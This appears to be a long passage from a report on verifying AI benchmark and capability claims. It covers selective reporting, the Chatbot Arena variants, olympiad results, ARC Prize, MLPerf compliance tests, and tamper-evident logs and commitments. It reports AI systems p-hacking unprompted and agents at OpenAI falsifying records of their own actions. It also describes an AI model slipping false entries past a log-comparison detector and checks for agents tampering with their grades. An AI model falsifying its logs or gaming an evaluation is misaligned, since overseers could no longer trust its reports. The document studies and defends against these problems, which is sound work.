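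The NeurIPS 2025 version of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* concludes that software-only methods are "fundamentally unreliable" and recommends secure hardware. This seems right for a provider that compresses a model lightly, diverts a small share of traffic or recognises its auditors. It is too pessimistic about careless resellers that replace an expensive model outright, since later fingerprint tests catch them for less than a dollar. The objection to log-probabilities is also weaker when an auditor compares an endpoint with its own earlier results, because averaging removes much of the noise.

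### Anonymous test accounts

An evaluator who suspects special treatment can open an account that the provider cannot connect with it. Under what it calls its "mystery shopper" policy, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis registers accounts under other domains and runs its tests from them. Besides the email address, a payment card, a network address or a sudden burst of 500 exam questions can reveal that the user is an evaluator. Using questions that resemble ordinary traffic and spreading them over several days and accounts can reduce this risk.

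Model Equality Testing can compare any two samples, so the evaluator can also use it without a trusted copy of the model, by comparing answers from its known account with answers from an anonymous one. If the evaluator sent both sets of queries at the same time with the same settings, a significant difference would be strong evidence of unequal treatment, although the provider might be trying out a new version on some customers. If the test finds no difference, both accounts may still be getting the same wrong model.

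### The need for a trusted copy

Most of the other tests need a trusted reference, which is easiest to get when the developer has published the weights. The evaluator can then apply the rank-based test to the benchmark answers themselves, because the test needs only one answer per question. This is better than testing the endpoint the day before, when another model might have been behind it. The test would not work on multiple-choice letters, which contain too little text, and its result applies only to the answers as a group. Tracing a single answer to a model requires running that model again on the same input.

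Some developers provide the reference themselves. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released K2 Vendor Verifier, a tool for checking other companies' hosted copies of its Kimi K2 model. It sends the same requests to Moonshot's endpoint and to the other hosts, then compares when each copy calls a tool and whether it formats the call correctly. Such a tool is well suited to finding faulty installations, a common reason for poor results, but a dishonest host could recognise the published test requests and treat them specially.

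Auditors can check a reseller of a closed model against the developer's official endpoint, but they have no comparable reference for checking the developer. If a developer ran its announced benchmark on a larger model than the one it sells, outsiders could only compare the published score with scores from the model customers get, and a lower score might be due to different settings. If the developer also put the larger model behind its official endpoint during outside tests, every fingerprint would match, because the auditor would have taken the reference from the same larger model.

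## Selective reporting of runs

A developer that runs a test many times and publishes only the best result breaches completeness, even though every published answer is genuine. It can also report only the best of several model versions, prompts, benchmarks or takes of a demonstration.

### Best-of-n with and without a label

Making n attempts and keeping the best is also an ordinary way to use AI. A programmer can ask for five versions of a bug fix and keep one that passes the project's tests. This costs about five times as much as one attempt, and it works only if the programmer can recognise a good version. *AI Agents That Matter* argues that evaluators should control for cost when they compare agents. Readers can do this only if the developer states n.

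If a system solves a question with probability p on each independent attempt, its pass@k for that question (the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds) is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The benchmark score is the average of this value over all questions, while single-attempt accuracy is the average of p. *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (Schmid, 2025) recommends measuring reliability with pass^k, the average of p^k, which requires all k attempts to succeed. This metric suits a customer-service agent that has to work every time.

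Suppose a system always solves 400 of 500 questions and has a 40% chance of solving each of the other 100. It averages 440 correct answers, or 88%. A developer who runs the whole test five times can report several different numbers.

| What the developer reports | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Average of the five runs | 88.0% |
| Best of the five runs | 89.1% |
| Pass@5 | 98.4% |
| Pass^5 | 80.2% |

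All four are honest under their own names. Without a label, readers will assume that any of them is single-attempt accuracy.

### How much luck adds

For a system with a true score of 88%, the standard error on 500 randomly drawn questions is √(0.88 × 0.12 / 500), or about 1.45 percentage points. This is roughly how far a typical score falls from the true one. If a developer tests 27 variants that all have this true score and whose errors are independent, the highest score should be about two standard errors too high, near 91%.

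Real errors are less independent because the variants answer the same questions. If the 500 questions happen to suit the model, all 27 variants score higher, and selecting the best one doesn't increase that shared gain. For the system with 100 uncertain questions, the best of 27 runs would average about 90%.

In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) measured how closely the scores of related models move together. Across 12 model families, the median correlation was 0.71, where 0 means the scores vary independently and 1 means they move together perfectly. At 0.71, the gain from selection is √(1 − 0.71), or about 0.54, times what it would be if the scores were independent.

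| Equally able variants tested | Expected best score, independent errors | Expected best score, correlation of 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| 2 | 88.8% | 88.4% |
| 5 | 89.7% | 88.9% |
| 10 | 90.2% | 89.2% |
| 27 | 90.9% | 89.6% |
| 100 | 91.6% | 90.0% |

The right correlation is hard to determine. In one model family that Yang and Chen trained themselves, it was 0.46 when they treated individual questions as random and 0.92 when they instead treated whole school subjects as random for one of the two benchmarks.

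Gains of one or two points are large enough to change who leads a benchmark. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, which also has 500 tasks, rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. It estimates that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high, because picking the highest of 173 scores rewards luck as well as ability. The top score would be inflated in this way even if every developer had submitted a single honest run, and hidden runs add to the inflation.

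### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site calls each contest a battle and uses the results to score the models, adjusting for the strength of each opponent. *The Leaderboard Illusion* drew on about two million battles and covered 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories in battles collected in the first three months of 2025. Meta had another 16 on the site's leaderboard for models that handle images.

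Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the site, so they could test the effect. They entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

The size of the advantage is disputed. The paper reports its simulated gain inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. The site's operators, now called Arena, replied that the result depended on the researchers' arbitrary assumption about how widely the variants' scores would vary. In Arena's analysis, 50 tests with 3,000 votes raised the best score by about 11 points, and the effect faded as new votes arrived.

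A rough calculation supports Arena's claim about the effect of luck. After 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard error of a score is about six points, so the highest score among 50 identical entries should be about 14 points too high.

Arena also pointed out that the two identical Cohere entries had overlapping margins of error, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer that can discard the lower score benefits from that noise. Willison was disappointed by Arena's first reply, in which Arena stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Outsiders still could not see the scores of the variants a company tested and dropped.

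In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators distinguish luck from real differences between variants and argue that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. This is a good defence if the developer releases the winning variant.

### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and advertised an Arena score of 1417. Its announcement, which Willison quotes, attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", which ranked second. The standard model that Meta released ranked 32nd when Arena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The Decoder cautions that score differences between models on Arena are often marginal.

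A drop of 30 places is too large to be due to luck. In the more than 2,000 battles that Arena published, the experimental version gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this model to please human voters. Meta had disclosed the difference, but only in a phrase that readers of the rankings would not see.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports. LeCun was leaving the company on bad terms when he said this, but his account fits what Arena found. A table of scores compiled this way does not show the performance of any single model that people can use.

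Arena then tightened its rules. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a company that wants a score published at launch, before general release, to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. A score based on votes from before the release stays "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. Nobody can stop the testing of a public model once it has begun.

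These rules address model switching and most of the effect of luck, but they do not reveal how many variants a company tried. Developers may still test several variants in private, receive the results confidentially and withdraw a variant before its score settles. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had recommended permanently publishing every score and limiting developers to, for example, three private variants at a time.

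### Selected prompts, demonstrations and papers

A developer with only one model can still choose among ways of testing it. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a six-point gap in Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores between the machines with the most and the least resources. The developer can also choose which benchmarks to report. If two systems are equally good, each will lead on about ten of 20 benchmarks by chance, and either developer could publish only the results where its system led.

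Researchers have many choices to make in experiments on how AI models behave. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency for a number seen earlier to pull later estimates towards it. She varied the model, prompt, questions and treatment of outliers across 2,430 versions of the experiment. Some versions showed strong anchoring, some showed none and some showed the reverse, so a researcher could have supported any of the three conclusions with real data.

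Demonstrations usually show only the takes that worked. In 2024 OpenAI promoted its video generator Sora with *Air Head*, a short film by the Toronto group shy kids. Patrick Cederberg, one of the makers, told the trade site fxguide that the group had generated roughly 300 times as much footage as it used. Film-makers also discard most of what they shoot, so this was not improper, but a viewer who judged Sora by the film alone would greatly overestimate how often it produced a usable shot.

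People also selected the output in a 2025 test of AI-written research. With the organisers' agreement, the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers by its AI Scientist system to a workshop at a machine-learning conference. The company said its staff had picked the three from those the system generated. Reviewers scored one highly enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as planned. The success rate of one in three therefore applies to papers that people had already judged promising, and the system's own rate could be much lower.

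The system may do some of the selecting itself. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) cites two studies in which AI research systems often p-hacked without being told to, trying different analyses until one gave a statistically significant result. A developer that reports one run of such a system may not know how many experiments the system discarded during that run.

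### Registering the plan

Medical researchers have long guarded against selective reporting by registering a trial before it starts. The equivalent for an AI test is a dated public document that fixes the model version, questions, settings, number of runs and scoring method. Vaccaro's template also covers the exact wording of every prompt, the retry limit, how refusals are treated and the history of pilot runs. The history matters because someone who tried 15 prompts may have registered the one that happened to score best.

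Few AI researchers have to register their studies in advance. *Reproducibility* (2025) noted that AI research venues did not require it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It gives full credit only if the developer states whether it registered in advance how it would interpret the results. The developer can register this publicly or, to keep sensitive details secret, with a credible third party.

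Registration works in medicine because the patients' data do not yet exist. An AI model usually exists before the plan is registered, so a developer can run the test, see the result and then register the plan that produced it. Thomas and colleagues address this problem by registering a procedure and applying it to the first suitable model released afterwards. They tried 11 configurations on 20 models in two tasks where they knew the right answer. When a configuration produced a false finding on one model, it did not produce one on the next model 73.9% of the time in one task and 72.7% in the other. Six of the 20 models came out after the researchers had registered the experiment. On the first of these, Grok 4.20, six of the seven configurations that had produced a false finding on the previous model did not produce one.

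This method suits researchers who use AI models as instruments. It is less useful for checking a developer's claim about one particular model, because the evaluator cannot wait for the next model. In that case, the evaluator can keep the model fixed and use questions written after the developer registers the plan.

### Counting, limiting and repeating attempts

A developer that publishes every run lets readers calculate the average. If it publishes only the best score and the number of attempts, readers can at least estimate how much luck contributed, as in the table for 27 variants. But Yang and Chen warn that declaring the number of attempts does not prove that the developer chose its candidates before it saw any benchmark results.

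When a developer doesn't report how many attempts it made, outsiders can estimate how many hidden attempts it would take to undermine a claim. Yang and Chen did this for the Open LLM Leaderboard, an older ranking of downloadable models. The leading model's advantage would have remained statistically significant if its developer had picked it from about 13 to 17 variants, assuming correlations of 0.42 to 0.56, but not from 27. This calculation doesn't show how many variants the developer actually tested. Of 394 gaps between adjacent models in the ranking from different providers, 391 were too small to be convincing even if there were no hidden attempts.

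An evaluator can also limit the number of submissions. For example, ARC Prize, which runs a set of puzzle benchmarks, has a single-run rule. A limit works only if the developer cannot practice on the same questions or enter again under another name.

An outsider can remove most of the luck from a reported score by repeating the evaluation, even without knowing how many runs the developer made. Suppose the developer announces 91% for a system whose true score is 88%. On 500 new questions of equal difficulty, the outsider will get 88% on average and has only about a 2% chance of reaching 91%. Xu and colleagues did something similar by splitting the tasks of existing benchmarks in half. On average across the benchmarks, the model that came first on one half scored 2.38 points higher or lower on the other.

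When an outsider repeats a test with new questions, a lower score is weak evidence that the developer hid other runs, because the score would also fall if the developer had run the test once and got lucky. The outsider can correct the published score but usually cannot tell how the developer got it. Reusing the original questions corrects the score less effectively, because any luck in the choice of questions remains.

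### Runs that nobody outside knows about

Registers and published counts cover only the runs that a developer discloses. A cryptographic commitment can prove that a plan existed on a certain date, but it cannot show that the developer had made no runs before then.

When a research group pays for access to somebody else's model, billing records could help establish how many times it ran a test. Suppose one run uses 10 million tokens. If the group was billed for 12 million tokens over the whole period, it could not have made a second full run on that account, though it might have used another account. A bill for 270 million tokens would be harder to interpret. The group might have made 27 runs, or it might have used most of the tokens to develop its scaffold or run other tests.

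A developer that runs its own model receives no bill for its test runs, so an auditor would need the logs of the software that assigns work to the company's machines. A short question-and-answer test would be hard to spot in those logs, but long agent tasks are easier. If each task takes 100 million tokens, 27 runs of a 500-task benchmark would use 1.35 trillion tokens. The auditor could also search stored prompts for the benchmark's questions to separate test runs from other work, but the developer decides how long to keep those prompts. If it has deleted them, the only remaining evidence may be the testimony of employees who saw the other scores.

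## Tests run or witnessed by the evaluator

A developer that tests its own model can delete the bad runs. An outside evaluator that conducts the test keeps its own records, and it may be able to rule out other problems, depending on what it controls. Secret questions stop people from preparing answers in advance, and a short deadline leaves people less time to help during the test. If the evaluator also runs the system on its own machines, it can see which programs are running and which addresses they contact. Organizers of the best-known contests have controlled the questions and the deadline but let the companies run their own models.

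### The 2025 mathematics olympiad

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), school students write proofs for six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model still in development had solved five of that year's problems and scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal.

OpenAI arranged its own marking. Three former IMO medallists independently graded each proof, according to a researcher's post quoted in Himalaya Times (2025). Google DeepMind gave its proofs to the olympiad's official graders, called coordinators. The coordinators applied the same criteria they use for students, according to the company's text, reprinted by IT-Online.

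IMO coordinators examine the mathematics thoroughly. In *IMO 2024 and 2025*, Chen (2025) describes how he and his colleagues wrote a marking scheme before seeing any scripts, read the scripts, and then met the leader of the student's team to agree each score. Coordinators don't have to work out who wrote a script because invigilators have already watched the students write it, but the AI companies ran their models privately.

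Dawn (2025) reports that the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google DeepMind's 35 points and said the graders had found its solutions clear and precise. But Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* quotes him as saying that the organisation "cannot validate the methods", including how much computing power the companies used, whether any human was involved and whether the results were reproducible. The word "officially" in Google DeepMind's announcement, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025), is therefore correct about the marks, but the official grading did not cover how the model had produced the proofs.

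Google DeepMind also said that its model had kept to the students' time limit of 4.5 hours, whereas its 2024 systems had needed two to three days. Even if a witness had confirmed this, the time limit would not have ruled out help from human experts. Chen, for example, wrote a full solution to the third problem in about an hour. There is no sign that anyone helped either model, but the IMO could not check.

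Outsiders could not repeat the results either. OpenAI called its model experimental and did not plan to release anything as good at mathematics for several months, according to a statement quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. Publicly available models did much worse on their own. Scientific American reports that none of the five models in a parallel test by the site MathArena produced a completely correct solution, although Chen recalls that the third problem was within reach of public models.

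The same month, a committee of the International Olympiad in Informatics discussed inviting AI companies to its own event (IOI, *IC 2025 Jul Minutes*, 2025). One member warned of the "immense backlash" at the IMO, much of it about a lack of transparency.

At the ICPC, a university programming contest held that September, Google DeepMind's model competed live under the organisers' guidance, starting ten minutes after the students. This is better evidence about timing than a company's own account. But the announcements omitted basic facts about the AI entries. Willison (2025) could not tell whether the models had been able to run the code they wrote, and ten days passed before an OpenAI researcher confirmed that his company's models could run code but had no internet access.

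Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores at the 2026 IMO. According to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026), companies received the problems only after the students had taken the exam and had to submit within a set time. Xiaohongshu says that the organisers graded its solutions and that the test strictly prohibited human intervention. A ban makes cheating a clearer offence, but it doesn't show whether someone at the company helped the model. Giving companies the problems after the exam also creates a new risk, because people soon discuss olympiad problems online and a model with internet access could find their solutions.

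### The AI Models Track

The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI), a contest where school students build machine-learning programs, scheduled a separate AI Models Track for August 2026. The track's rules address many of the complaints about the IMO. Each AI system receives three problems a day for two days, at the same time as the students, and has six hours each day.

A person may start the system with a prompt that the organisers supply. If the system stops, the person may enter a second standard prompt to continue the run. Staff may watch the output and restart a failed service, but they may not solve, correct or edit anything. The system must submit its own work and then write a short report on each problem.

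IOAI requires companies to declare internet access, search tools, code execution, private tools, multiple agents and any human-written prompts or scaffolding. They must also report the cost and the number of tokens. A system may submit up to 50 solutions per problem. The organisers run each submitted program on standard hardware, so a company can't just claim a better score than its program achieved.

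The companies still run the AI systems that write those programs. In six hours, an engineer could solve a problem meant for students and pass the code to the system, which would then submit it with the correct credentials. A company might also abuse the permission to restart a failed service by describing a run that was going badly as a technical fault.

The rules reserve awards for publicly accessible models whose results the jury can independently reproduce. Companies may enter internal models, but these receive only a ranking for reference. This gives companies a reason to enter systems that outsiders can check. However, IOAI's *AI Model Track* website describes a procedure that relies on transcripts rather than repeating the test. Companies that want a medal submit confidential records of both sessions, including timestamped inputs and outputs, every tool call and any human-written system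 prompts. Jury members then have up to four weeks to review them.

Reading a transcript can expose an undeclared tool, but the company that supplies the transcript could have altered it. Running the model again would independently check its ability, but if the company had updated its endpoint in the meantime, the jury would be testing a different model. Readers of the rankings should therefore consider how the jury verified each result, as well as how many results it verified.

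Companies can't withdraw after taking part, so they can't hide a bad result completely. But after seeing its percentile, a company has 48 hours to choose whether to appear under its own name or a pseudonym. Each company can enter up to three systems. If it can choose separately for each, it could put its name on the best and use pseudonyms for the others. The ranking would still include every result, but readers couldn't tell which of the pseudonymous ones belonged to that company.

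### ARC Prize

ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, tests commercial models itself instead of accepting companies' scores. Its *Official Testing Policy* divides the puzzles into three sets. Anyone can practise on the public set. ARC Prize tests commercial models on a semi-private set and restricts a private set to a few trusted parties and the hidden ranking in its prize competition.

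The middle group is only semi-private because ARC Prize has to send the questions to the companies' endpoints. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that this makes AI tests harder to protect than school exams. A company receives the full text of every question and can store it, while a student remembers little of an exam paper. NIST avoids much of this risk in its face-recognition tests by running all vendors' software in a standard environment on images it keeps secret, often after the test as well. Developers of the most capable AI models rarely hand over their software like this.

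ARC Prize requires every provider to agree not to retain the questions, but acknowledges that some may leak over time, so it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. The agreement gives ARC Prize grounds to complain if it discovers a breach, but no way to check whether a provider has deleted the data.

For each test, ARC Prize publishes its testing software and a configuration file with the model's name, reasoning level and token limit. For the first two versions of the benchmark, it also publishes the model's outputs, costs and scores on individual tasks. The third version consists of interactive games, and readers can watch replays of the model's moves. When ARC Prize leaves out a reasoning level, it says so and explains why, which makes it harder to omit a bad result unnoticed.

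Tools are off by default, and ARC Prize avoids web search because it could leak the questions. Any exception would have to appear in the configuration file. But the file controls only what ARC Prize requests. A provider could still run a search engine, a larger model or several attempts behind its endpoint, and the published file would look the same.

The limit of $10,000 per run has a similar weakness. It prevents a declared system from getting a high score through unlimited attempts, but a provider could spend more on its own machines than it charged. ARC Prize also requires commercial providers to earn more than $10 million a month, on the theory that companies with many customers are under pressure to make models that work well in general. That is a reason to expect less tuning to the benchmark, but it is weak evidence that any particular answer came from the declared system.

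Outside teams that want a verified score for their own system face stricter checks. They must publish the whole solution and package it as a Kaggle notebook, a document of code that runs online. ARC Prize reviews the code for unknown endpoints and any attempt to record the questions. It then swaps in the semi-private tasks and runs the notebook with its own account credentials. The run must finish within 12 hours and stay within the same $10,000 limit. First Proof used a similar arrangement for mathematics.

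This would expose a hidden answer file in the code or a call to a contractor's server. But as with First Proof, it can't show what happens inside a commercial model that the code calls.

ARC Prize also compares a system's scores on semi-private and public tasks. A large gap may mean that the team tuned the system to the public tasks.

| Benchmark version | Set on which ARC Prize expects higher scores | Largest accepted gap |
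|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Public | 10 percentage points |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Neither, because difficulty is closely matched | 3 percentage points |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Semi-private | 15 percentage points |

The three-point limit is tight. Suppose each set had 120 tasks drawn at random from the same pool, and a system could solve half of that pool. Chance alone would put its two scores more than three points apart about 65% of the time. Matching the sets carefully would make this less likely, but a gap slightly over the limit is still poor evidence of cheating. A small gap doesn't rule out cheating, because a developer that had obtained both sets would do well on both. ARC Prize treats a gap that narrows over the years as a possible sign that the semi-private tasks have leaked.

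According to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, the newest version, in July 2026, and GPT-6 scored 99.95% in September. Models from Google and Anthropic passed 97% by November. A leak at one company is unlikely to explain all three results, although each company's endpoints had received semi-private tasks in earlier tests. The replays can help detect memorisation, because a model that had memorised a game could go straight to the winning moves, while one seeing it for the first time would usually have to explore.

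ARC Prize can also test a model with either a standard scaffold or one that uses the provider's own memory features. It reports these results separately, so readers need to check that they are comparing scores from the same scaffold.

If ARC Prize suspects manipulation, it investigates and consults its academic panel, which reviews the policy but not every result. It can remove the result, announce the removal and ban the party permanently. The threat of these penalties matters most to companies that expect to submit another model. ARC Prize takes donations from AI companies but says that donors get no influence or special access.

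### MLPerf and forecasting contests

Some organisers let companies run the test themselves but check for particular kinds of cheating. MLPerf Inference, a set of benchmarks from the industry group MLCommons, measures how fast hardware and software can run AI models at a required accuracy. A company could cheat by producing accurate answers when MLPerf measures accuracy and faster, less accurate ones when it measures speed. It could also store answers and reuse them when a question is repeated.

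One of MLPerf's compliance tests records some of the answers from a timed run and compares them with those from the accuracy run. Another sends the same question repeatedly. A system that does the full calculation each time should take about as long as usual, while one that has stored the answer will be much faster. A third test changes the random seeds that select and order the questions, which would slow down a system tuned to the usual order.

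Companies run these tests and submit the logs with their results. Competitors can examine the submissions before publication, and MLCommons can audit some of them. Competitors know the likely tricks and have a motive to look for them, because they lose sales to a false result. The tests still run on the company's own machines, however, so a system that detected a compliance test could behave properly until the test ended.

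Forecasting contests have an advantage because no answer key exists when the AI makes its prediction. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments for bots and forbids a human in the loop. Developers may improve a bot's general code but may not adjust its forecast on a particular question. Metaculus has bots post their reasoning with their forecasts, and it asks prize-winners to explain how their bots work.

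These requirements make it easier to spot a bot whose explanations don't match its numbers, but they can't reveal a developer who reads the bot's forecast, changes 60% to 80% and asks a model to write a suitable explanation. A developer could feasibly check every forecast by hand. At ten minutes per question, a 400-question tournament would take about 67 hours of work over several months. To enforce the rule properly, Metaculus would have to run the bots itself, and any bot that called a commercial model would still depend on that model's endpoint.

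### Reproduction after release

Once a developer releases a model, outsiders can repeat the test without asking permission. The developer can't easily tell them from ordinary customers, so to keep deceiving them it would have to provide the hidden expert or larger model to every customer. If the developer publishes the weights, outsiders can run the model themselves instead of using the developer's endpoint, as they did when they found that Reflection 70B fell short of its announced scores.

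After the 2026 IMO, the investor Deedy Das gave the problems to four leading AI models and said that all of them scored 42 out of 42. His result is also a self-report, and it does not show that Xiaohongshu's model wrote the proofs it submitted. But it makes secret human help less likely, because a company could have reached a perfect score without it. Evidence of this kind was weaker in 2025, when outsiders got the public model Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve five of that year's six problems but gave it hints about which methods to try.

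Testing Xiaohongshu's claim directly requires the same model that was used in the contest. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company said it would publish the weights of dots-note-3.0 "in the near future" but gave no date. The model was still in beta, so the company could improve it before release. If the company had published a hash of the weights on the day of the contest, outsiders could later have confirmed that they had the same file.

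Published questions also become less useful as tests, because later models may train on them. Vals AI runs models on programming-olympiad problems from three different years, and reports that the 2026 problems came out after the models in its comparison had been trained. Gemini 4 Argon scored 100% on the 2026 problems, so memorisation can't explain that result.

Vals AI also checks after each run that the grading files haven't changed, in case the agent tampered with its own grade. Another difficulty with reproduction is that outsiders have to make their own choices about how to run the test. In Vals AI's evaluation, Claude Sonnet 5 used up its output limit on 13 of 18 problems before writing any code, and the scaffold then let it continue. An evaluator that stopped the model at the limit might have reported a much lower score for the same weights.

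Organisers can make reproduction easier or harder by what they publish. IOAI plans to release the tasks and data from its AI Models Track within six weeks, so that anyone can try them. But its rules allow it to publish only percentiles for the original entries, not their scores, so anyone who reruns a model will have no official score to compare with their own.

Outsiders can check whether an announced result was typical by repeating the test many times. Suppose a company reports that its model solved all six problems in a contest, and outsiders find that the released version solves each one 60% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the model would solve all six in a single run only about 5% of the time. Only records from the original run could show whether the company had been lucky, picked its best run, used a better scaffold or had human help.

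## Logs, signatures and watermarks

Records from the original run can settle questions that a rerun leaves open, but only if outsiders can trust the records. The table lists the main ways to prevent undetected changes to a record or link an output to a source, and the claims that each supports.

| Record | What it is | Claims it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | A log in which each entry's hash depends on all earlier entries | Integrity, once an outsider holds the latest hash |
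| Commitment | A published hash of answers or a plan that the author reveals later | Integrity, from the date of publication |
| Signed model file | The developer's signature on the hashes of the weights | Identity, if the evaluator runs the weights |
| Signed response | The provider's signature on a prompt and its answer | Integrity, and the provider's word for identity |
| Notarised web session | Evidence that a transcript came from a particular server | Integrity, and the identity of the company but not the model |
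| Content credential | A signed note in a file about the tool that made it | Identity of the tool, while the note stays attached |
| Text watermark | A hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words | Identity of the company whose model was involved, in long passages |

None of these methods can establish exclusivity or completeness alone, because a genuine record may leave out a helper or a bad run.

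### Hash chains

A hash chain makes later edits to a log visible. If rᵢ is entry number i, H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to", the hash stored with each entry is

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ).

Suppose a developer logs a 500-question test this way, with one entry per question. If somebody later corrects the answer to question 212, h₂₁₂ and every hash after it change. An evaluator who received h₅₀₀ on the day of the test would notice that it no longer matched. If no outsider holds any of the hashes, the developer can correct the answer, recalculate the last 289 hashes in a fraction of a second and present an unbroken chain.

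A hash chain also doesn't show whether an entry was true when the software wrote it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added a hash chain to aider, a scaffold for coding agents, and made aider falsify its own records. In 14 runs aider left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it invented a sentence. All 28 records passed the chain's check.

Logs can have gaps even when nobody is dishonest. When a model sent several tool calls at once, the unmodified SWE-agent scaffold rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This fault and a similar one affected 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs with one model.

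*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that signatures and hash chains cannot reveal an event that the log's only writer left out. The same argument applies to hidden test runs. One developer might run a test once, while another runs it 27 times and submits only the best log. The two submitted logs could be identical, so no check of the log alone can tell the developers apart. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging system for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals because it protects the events it receives but can't guarantee that it receives them all.

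### A log that the tested system cannot write

To fix this, Dai and colleagues kept a second log outside the scaffold. It recorded everything that passed between the scaffold and the model, every program the agent started and every file it changed. They then compared the two logs. Entries found only in the outside log had been omitted from the scaffold's log, and entries found only in the scaffold's log had been invented or altered.

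On runs with a model not used before, this comparison caught 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. AI reviewers who read only the scaffold's log did much worse in an earlier set of runs, where two of the three noticed 49% of the alterations, and the third noticed 85% but also wrongly flagged 42% of the unaltered records. Transcript review therefore works best when someone other than the developer records the transcript.

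An AI model given the comparison's rules got 35 false entries past it by repeating genuine sentences from the same record. After the researchers changed one line of the rules, all 50 of the model's further attempts failed.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that agents under test at OpenAI in 2026 falsified some records of their own actions. Evaluators should therefore keep logs where the tested system cannot write to them.

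The model's provider may hold another independent record. Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, and all matched the outside log exactly. This check takes little effort when a research group uses somebody else's model. It doesn't help when a developer tests its own model on its own machines, because the developer controls every copy of the record.

### Commitments, timestamps and public logs

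A commitment fixes a text without revealing it. The author joins the text m to a long random number s and publishes

c = H(s ‖ m).

Later the author reveals s and m, and anyone can recalculate c. Without the random number, an outsider could discover a committed multiple-choice answer by hashing A, B, C and D and seeing which result matched c.

Both the evaluator and the developer can use commitments. If the evaluator commits to its answer key, it cannot change the key undetected after seeing the developer's answers. If the developer commits to its answers before the evaluator publishes the key, it cannot have copied them from the published version, although it could have used a leaked one. Dai and colleagues committed to their detection rules before the final set of runs, which shows that they did not adjust the rules to fit those results.

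Since publishing a hash takes almost no effort, a developer could commit to ten sets of answers and reveal only the best. The evaluator can prevent this by accepting only one commitment from each entrant.

The date of a commitment also needs outside confirmation, because a developer can change the date on its own website. Under a standard called RFC 3161, a timestamping service receives a file's hash, adds the time and signs both, without seeing the file. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording agent runs, uses such timestamps alongside its own signatures.

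A timestamp proves that a record existed by a certain time, but the record could be much older. An evaluator can show that a run started after a certain moment by issuing a random number then and requiring the developer to include it in every prompt. The developer could still insert the number into an old log, unless someone else signs the prompts and answers together.

A public append-only log makes it harder to backdate or withdraw a commitment. Such logs usually arrange entries in a tree of hashes, where each hash covers the two below it, up to a single root hash. In a log with a million entries, about 20 hashes are enough to prove that a given entry is included. Anyone who has kept an old root hash can check that the operator has only added entries since then.

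The operator could still show different versions of the log to different people, so users need to compare the roots they receive. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that people must still trust an organisation that runs both the log and the system it records.

### Signed model files

Unlike a hash alone, a digital signature identifies who made it, as long as the signer keeps the private key secret. The signer uses the key to produce a code for a particular file, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key signed exactly this file, but the file could already have been false at that point.

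The Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of its tool for signing AI models in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). The tool signs the hashes of a model's files, and users who download the model recalculate the hashes and compare them with the signed ones. Developers can also use Sigstore, a service that links a signature to an online identity and records it in a public log. Google (2025) recommends this option because the log ensures that every user gets the same model, though this protects only users who verify what they download.

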